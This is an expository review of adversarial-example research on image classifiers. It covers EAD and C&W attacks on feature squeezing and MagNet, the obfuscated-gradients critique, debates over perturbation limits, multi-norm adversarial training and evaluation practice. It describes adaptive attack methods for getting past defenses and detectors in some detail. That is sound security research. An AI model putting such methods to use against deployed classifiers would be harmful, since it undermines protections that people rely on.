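### An earlier attack and the reply to it

He, Wei and colleagues had bypassed feature squeezing the year before, in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defense. They modified the C&W attack to follow gradients from the classifier on both the original and the smoothed image. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values, and rounding has no useful gradient, so they left this step out of the gradient calculation but included it when they computed the score. They kept only images that fooled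 the classifier and scored below 0.3076, the threshold in an early version of the defense. The attack worked on every image they tried, with an average L2 distortion of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.601 on CIFAR-10.

Xu and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper, by which time they had lowered the MNIST threshold to 0.0029, far below the average score of 0.209 for the examples that He and colleagues had built. When they reran the attack against their own classifier with the new threshold, its non-targeted success rate fell to 68 percent. They also objected that the attacker could change any pixel by any amount. This always allows a misclassification, they argued, but often with an image that looks unrecognizable or obviously suspicious. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, the non-targeted attack succeeded on 1 percent of images and the targeted attack on none.

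The clipped test is not convincing, because an attack that relies on changes of 0.8 or 0.9 may well fail when clipping reduces them to 0.3. A real attacker under that limit would search within it from the start. The unclipped test also looks weak beside EAD's results at κ = 30 against the same classifier and threshold.

| MNIST | Adaptive attack, rerun by Xu and colleagues | L2 | EAD, κ = 30 | L2 |
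|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted | 68% | 2.80 | 95% | 3.26 |
| Next class | 44% | 4.14 | 97% | 4.45 |
| Least likely | 24% | 4.67 | 93% | 4.77 |

EAD got past the detector far more often than the adaptive attack did, even though it didn't use the detector and added only slightly more L2 distortion. The comparison is rough, since the two groups used different images and probably averaged distortion over different subsets. But it suggests that the adaptive attack was a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do.

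Xu and colleagues also tried choosing the binarization cutoff at random around 0.5. This lowered the adaptive attack's non-targeted success rate from 68 to 17 percent, but an attacker who planned for three possible cutoffs raised it back to 46.5 percent. Sharma and Chen did not test EAD against a random cutoff.

A limit of 0.3 per pixel would in principle also exclude Sharma and Chen's MNIST results, since all their examples exceed it on average. But Xu and colleagues are poorly placed to reject EAD's images on that ground, because their own 98.2 percent includes detections of examples from attacks that exceed the limit. Six of the ten attack configurations in their MNIST evaluation did so, with average L∞ distortions between 0.656 and 1.0.

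The complaint about appearance doesn't depend on the 0.3 limit. Xu and colleagues had already made it about Osadchy and colleagues' proposal to beat similar filters by increasing the perturbation. The complaint is a good answer to I-FGSM on MNIST but, judging from the printed pictures, a weaker one to EAD at κ = 30.

The reply doesn't work at all on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues never ran the adaptive attack there, because they lacked a suitable implementation of the non-local means filter, and the detector already failed their ordinary tests when changes were tightly limited. FGSM, which takes a single gradient step and uses no knowledge of the detector, fooled the classifier on 85 percent of images with changes of about 0.016 per pixel. The detector missed 79 percent of those, so the attack beat the whole system on roughly two images in three. Mądry and colleagues had trained their CIFAR-10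 model against changes twice that size. Sharma and Chen added that the C&W attack, which the detector had caught every time, also evades it at a higher κ.

Xu and colleagues do not appear to have answered the preprint directly. In a workshop talk in April 2019, a year after its release, they presented the same detection rates and adaptive test. They again concluded that feature squeezing favours the defender against attackers who adapt.

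### The same attack on MagNet

EAD also got past MagNet, a defense by Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen that uses autoencoders, networks trained to compress an image and rebuild it. MagNet rejects images that its autoencoders rebuild poorly and passes rebuilt versions of the rest to the classifier. Carlini and Wagner had already broken it with an attack that exploited their knowledge of the autoencoders. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018), Lu, Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues attacked MagNet without using that knowledge. They built non-targeted examples on the undefended classifier from 1,000 images per dataset. EAD's best success rate was 90.2 percent on MNIST and 79.8 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 and 52 percent for the C&W attack.

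Raising κ did not let the C&W attack beat MagNet on MNIST. Lu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 40 in steps of 5, and the attack's success rate never exceeded 10 percent, because MagNet's detectors catch more examples as κ rises. EAD did best at a moderate κ of 15. Its success where C&W failed is better evidence for the value of the L1 term than the attack on feature squeezing, where C&W also succeeded once κ was high enough. Enlarging MagNet's autoencoders and adding two detectors lowered EAD's best success rate on MNIST only to 66.3 percent.

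Lu and colleagues trained their own copies of MagNet and could not reproduce the strong results in the original paper, so the original may have been harder to beat. Most of their L1 figures for EAD on MNIST must also be wrong, because they are smaller than the matching L2 figures, and an image's L1 distortion is never less than its L2 distortion. The success rates may still be correct, but the L1 figures can't be used to judge how small EAD's changes were.

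## What the results meant for testing defenses

A successful attack disproves the claim made for a defense if the attacker kept to the stated threat model. If the attacker went outside it, the claim may still be true, but the attack shows how little it covers. A threat model can also fail to capture what people want from a classifier, such as reading a digit correctly whenever a person can. Showing this takes an argument about which altered images matter, as well as an attack.

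The attack on feature squeezing stayed within the threat model, so it counts against the claim that the detector catches attackers who do not account for it. The attack on the Madry model exceeded the limit of 0.3 per pixel, so it did not contradict the main claim, though it did contradict the secondary claim about L2. Sharma and Chen also called the limit unrealistic, which is a criticism of the threat model itself.

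In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 and counted only failures within the threat model each defense's makers had chosen. They wrote that it is often easy to find adversarial examples by violating a threat model. An attack that succeeds within the threat model shows that the original tests were inadequate and the security claims wrong.

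Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from a defense's design, such as rounding pixel values or transforming the image at random. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. They ran the image through the real defense but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation wherever a step had no useful gradient. If a step was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. One of the defenses, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its makers' tests but 30 percent against the new attack, with changes to each pixel limited to 0.031 in both cases. The Madry defense, which doesn't use this encoding, kept 47 percent.

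Athalye and colleagues did not overturn the claims for the Madry defense, but they cited Sharma and Chen as evidence that training only on L∞ examples gives "limited robustness" under other distance measures. It is fair to use an attack from outside the threat model to warn about a defense's scope, although the evidence was thin at the time. Sharma and Chen had attacked one MNIST model, and Athalye and colleagues tested the Madry defense only on CIFAR-10.

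### For and against fixed limits

Athalye and colleagues asked for specific claims that others can test, such as 90 percent accuracy against a white-box attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.031. Anyone who gets the accuracy lower within that limit has refuted the claim, regardless of how the images look. A shared limit also makes defenses comparable. At 0.015 per pixel on CIFAR-10, the Madry defense kept over 70 percent accuracy, while a variant called cascade adversarial training kept about 15 percent. Some limit is necessary because an attacker without one can replace the whole image.

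They also said that a threat model should not constrain the attacker unrealistically, but their examples concern knowledge and computing power. They said, for instance, that an attacker should at least know the architecture and training method and be able to query the model. They gave no rule for choosing a distance measure or a value of ε, the choices Sharma and Chen had objected to.

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, called the choice of threat model "often arbitrary" and supported this with a much simpler attack than EAD. They shifted every pixel up or down by the same amount and clipped the result to the valid range. On an image of a digit, this mostly changes the background colour. A large enough upward shift raises the entire black background above the thresholds in the Madry model's first layer. The models from the Madry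 group's MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges performed reasonably well within their perturbation limits, but worse than undefended models beyond those limits.

This is a better argument against the 0.3 limit than EAD's images, because hardly anyone would dispute that a white digit on a grey background is legible. It also counts against Sharma and Chen's remedy of adding L1 or L2. Most MNIST pixels are black, so adding 0.4 to each pixel produces an L1 distortion of about 250 and an L2 distortion of about 10. An attacker allowed that much distortion by either measure could erase the digit.

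Brown, Carlini and colleagues went furthest in this direction in 2018 by proposing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest, which had no distance limit. Attackers could submit any image that human judges agreed was clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle, and a defense had to avoid every confident mistake. The contest comes closer to testing what people want from a classifier, but it needs human judges and does little to show which of two broken defenses is better.

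### Training against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, gave a theoretical reason to expect that adding L1 to adversarial training has a cost. They analysed a simple task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label most of the time, and d weak features, each of which is random noise around a mean of

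yη, with η = α/√d

where α is a constant. A classifier can rely on the strong feature or on the sum of the weak ones, which averages yα√d.

An L∞ attacker who shifts every feature by 2η, a tiny amount when d is large, reverses the averages of all the weak features and barely moves the strong one. An L1 attacker with a total change of 2 can flip the strong feature but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. A classifier that uses only the strong feature or only the weak ones therefore resists one attacker and fails against the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier has an error rate of at least 50 percent when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They also cautioned that real data are much more complicated.

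On real images the conflict is milder. Tramèr and Boneh built an adversarial example for each norm and trained on either all of them or the one with the highest loss. EAD was too slow for training, and the L1 version of PGD changes only one pixel per step, so they devised a faster L1 attack, SLIDE, which changes many influential pixels at once. They scored models by union accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly when the attacker can choose the most effective norm for each image. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 4/255 for L∞ and about 7.8 for L1, training on the higher-loss example gave 61.1 percent union accuracy, compared with 16.4 percent for training on L∞ alone. Two separate models, each tested only on the attack it was trained against, reached 71.0 percent for L∞ and 66.2 percent for L1, so using a single model for both lowered accuracy by at least five points.

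Results were worse on MNIST, where union accuracy over L1, L2 and L∞ was only about 50 percent. The networks again learned thresholds and showed the same gradient masking as the Madry model.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) improved on this by combining the norms within a single attack. At every step, the attack tries a move suited to each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The table compares training on this attack with training on L∞ alone. The perturbation limits for L∞, L2 and L1 are 0.3, 2.0 and 10 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10.

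| Accuracy | MNIST, L∞ only | MNIST, all three | CIFAR-10, L∞ only | CIFAR-10, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.1% | 98.3% | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| L∞ attacks | 90.3% | 62.7% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| L2 attacks | 13.6% | 67.9% | 57.3% | 64.3% |
| L1 attacks | 4.2% | 65.0% | 16.0% | 53.0% |
| Union | 3.7% | 58.4% | 15.6% | 47.0% |

Sharma and Chen's suggestion therefore works, but it reduces accuracy by an amount that depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by two or three points on unaltered images and against L∞ attacks. On MNIST, accuracy against L∞ attacks falls by almost 28 points, probably because thresholds alone are no longer enough. The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that L1 is the more important addition, since training on L∞ alone already gave fair protection against L2 at this limit.

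L∞ training still leaves the same gap. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues tested 30 defenses under four distance measures. Three of the strongest L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models kept 67 to 68 percent accuracy under L∞ attacks and 63 to 70 percent under L2, but only 8 to 10 percent under L1. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a similar gap for ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses. Their accuracy averaged 23.5 points lower under the worst of several norms than under L∞, and the L∞-trained models examined in detail were consistently weakest under L1.

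The best multi-norm results of 2026 improve only modestly on earlier ones. *S2O* (2026) describes a training method that discourages correlations between a network's weights. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 2/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, the method reached a union accuracy of 59.9 percent and an accuracy of 87.1 percent on unaltered images. When the L∞ limit was raised to 8/255 and the L2 limit to 1.5, union accuracy fell to 37.5 percent and accuracy on unaltered images to 74.9 percent. Both union scores are less than a point above those of a 2024 method by Jiang and Singh. On harder datasets, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each image among several specialized networks, achieved 18.23 percent on CIFAR-100 and 39.65 percent on ImageNet-100. Maini and colleagues' method, by then almost seven years old, was within four points on both.

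### Attacks that no list of norms covers

An L1 limit lets an attacker spread the change across many pixels or concentrate it in a few. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three L1 attacks with an additional cap on the change to each colour value. On models without adversarial training, attacks with caps of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97 percent of their success, while the largest single change typically fell by 80 percent. So L1 attacks don't generally need the near-total changes to single pixels that EAD made on MNIST. Results varied more on adversarially trained models. The Madry MNIST model uses thresholds, so L1 attacks on it probably do need large changes.

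Training on several norms also leaves a model vulnerable to other kinds of change. When Tramèr and Boneh allowed small rotations and shifts as well as L∞ changes, an L∞-trained MNIST model had a union accuracy of 0.2 percent. Training on both raised this to 83.8 percent, but an attacker who combined a smaller rotation with a smaller L∞ change, keeping each within its share of the budget, lowered it to 62.6 percent. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang and colleagues built a test from attacks absent from training, including some that imitate fog and snow, and found that existing defenses gave little protection.

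If the limits are made too wide, they can include changes that really alter an image's class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) deals with the opposite mistake, in which an image's class changes but the model's answer doesn't. The researchers altered images so that people saw a different class, while staying within limits where the model had learned to keep its answer, or provably would. The model kept its answer, which was now wrong. For some images, a limit may be both too wide and too narrow, because the same distance that excludes a harmless change of background can include a change from one digit to another.

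### Testing at every strength

Sharma and Chen's second paper recommends testing a defense at the maximum strength at which the images still look similar to the originals. Someone then has to decide what still looks similar. Reporting accuracy over a whole range of ε avoids this, because readers can apply their own limit. If d(x) is the smallest distortion at which any of the attacks fools the model on image x, the curve is

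ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε

Sharma and Chen's tables report average distortions at different values of κ, so readers can't use them to plot accuracy against ε.

The curve also helps expose bad attacks. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that success should rise with ε and reach 100 percent when there is no limit, since an unlimited attacker can always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack needs improving. By this check, the C&W attack's failure against MagNet on MNIST was not evidence that MagNet was robust, because the attack had no distortion limit. They also recommended counting a defense as beaten on an image if any attack works on it, because each attack may fail on most images even when most images are vulnerable to at least one.

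RobustBench made part of this routine. It ranks defenses with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes Croce and Hein's FAB and one attack that uses no gradients. It tests every defense the same way, but only under L∞ and L2, and at a single ε for each leaderboard. Scionis and colleagues showed how much the choice of ε matters by ranking the models again at ten values. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places, but they saw only one pair swap order above the standard ε, so most of the L∞ reordering must happen at smaller values of ε.

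Scionis and colleagues instead estimate the whole curve with a larger pool of attacks under L0, L1, L2 and L∞. More computation can only lower the curve, so a defense that already looks worse after a quick test can't improve its result in a longer one. But every attack in the pool follows gradients, and they acknowledge that their method can't faithfully test defenses that obscure gradients. Gradient masking like that in the Madry MNIST model could therefore make the results misleading.

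### Why raising κ does not replace an adaptive attack

EAD's objective contains nothing about a detector. Raising κ happened to work against feature squeezing, but it did not rescue the C&W attack against MagNet. An adaptive attack would put the detector into the objective, for instance by adding a penalty whenever the detection score exceeds its threshold:

minimize c · f(x, t) + λ · max(0, score(x) − threshold) + distortion

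Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. Athalye and colleagues' workaround would handle binarization. They defeated a similar defense, which reduces the bit depth of images, by rounding as usual but computing the gradient as if rounding changed nothing.

If an attack that uses no knowledge of a detector gets past it, the detector also fails against better-informed attackers, so the simpler attack is enough. Athalye and colleagues used high-confidence examples built on the classifier alone to get past a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input lies relative to its neighbours. Accuracy fell to 5 percent with changes limited to 0.031 per pixel. High confidence therefore doesn't always require the large changes that Xu and colleagues had complained about.

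For a defender, surviving the simpler method proves much less. If feature squeezing had withstood every value of κ, an attack aimed at the detection score might still have beaten it. Because an attacker needs only one method that works, the defender has to show that none does. Sharma and Chen's advice to test stronger settings is sound as a minimum, but a defender who did only that would have tested only one kind of attack.

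An adaptive attack can be too weak, as in Xu and colleagues' clipped test. Shirian and colleagues found that their L1 attacks succeeded up to 88 percentage points more often when they searched within the cap from the start than when the results were clipped to the same cap afterwards. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defenses whose makers had already tried adaptive attacks. They found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen and had to tailor the attack to each defense. Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that weak evaluations were still slowing progress even on small image perturbations, and that safeguards for language models are harder still to test.
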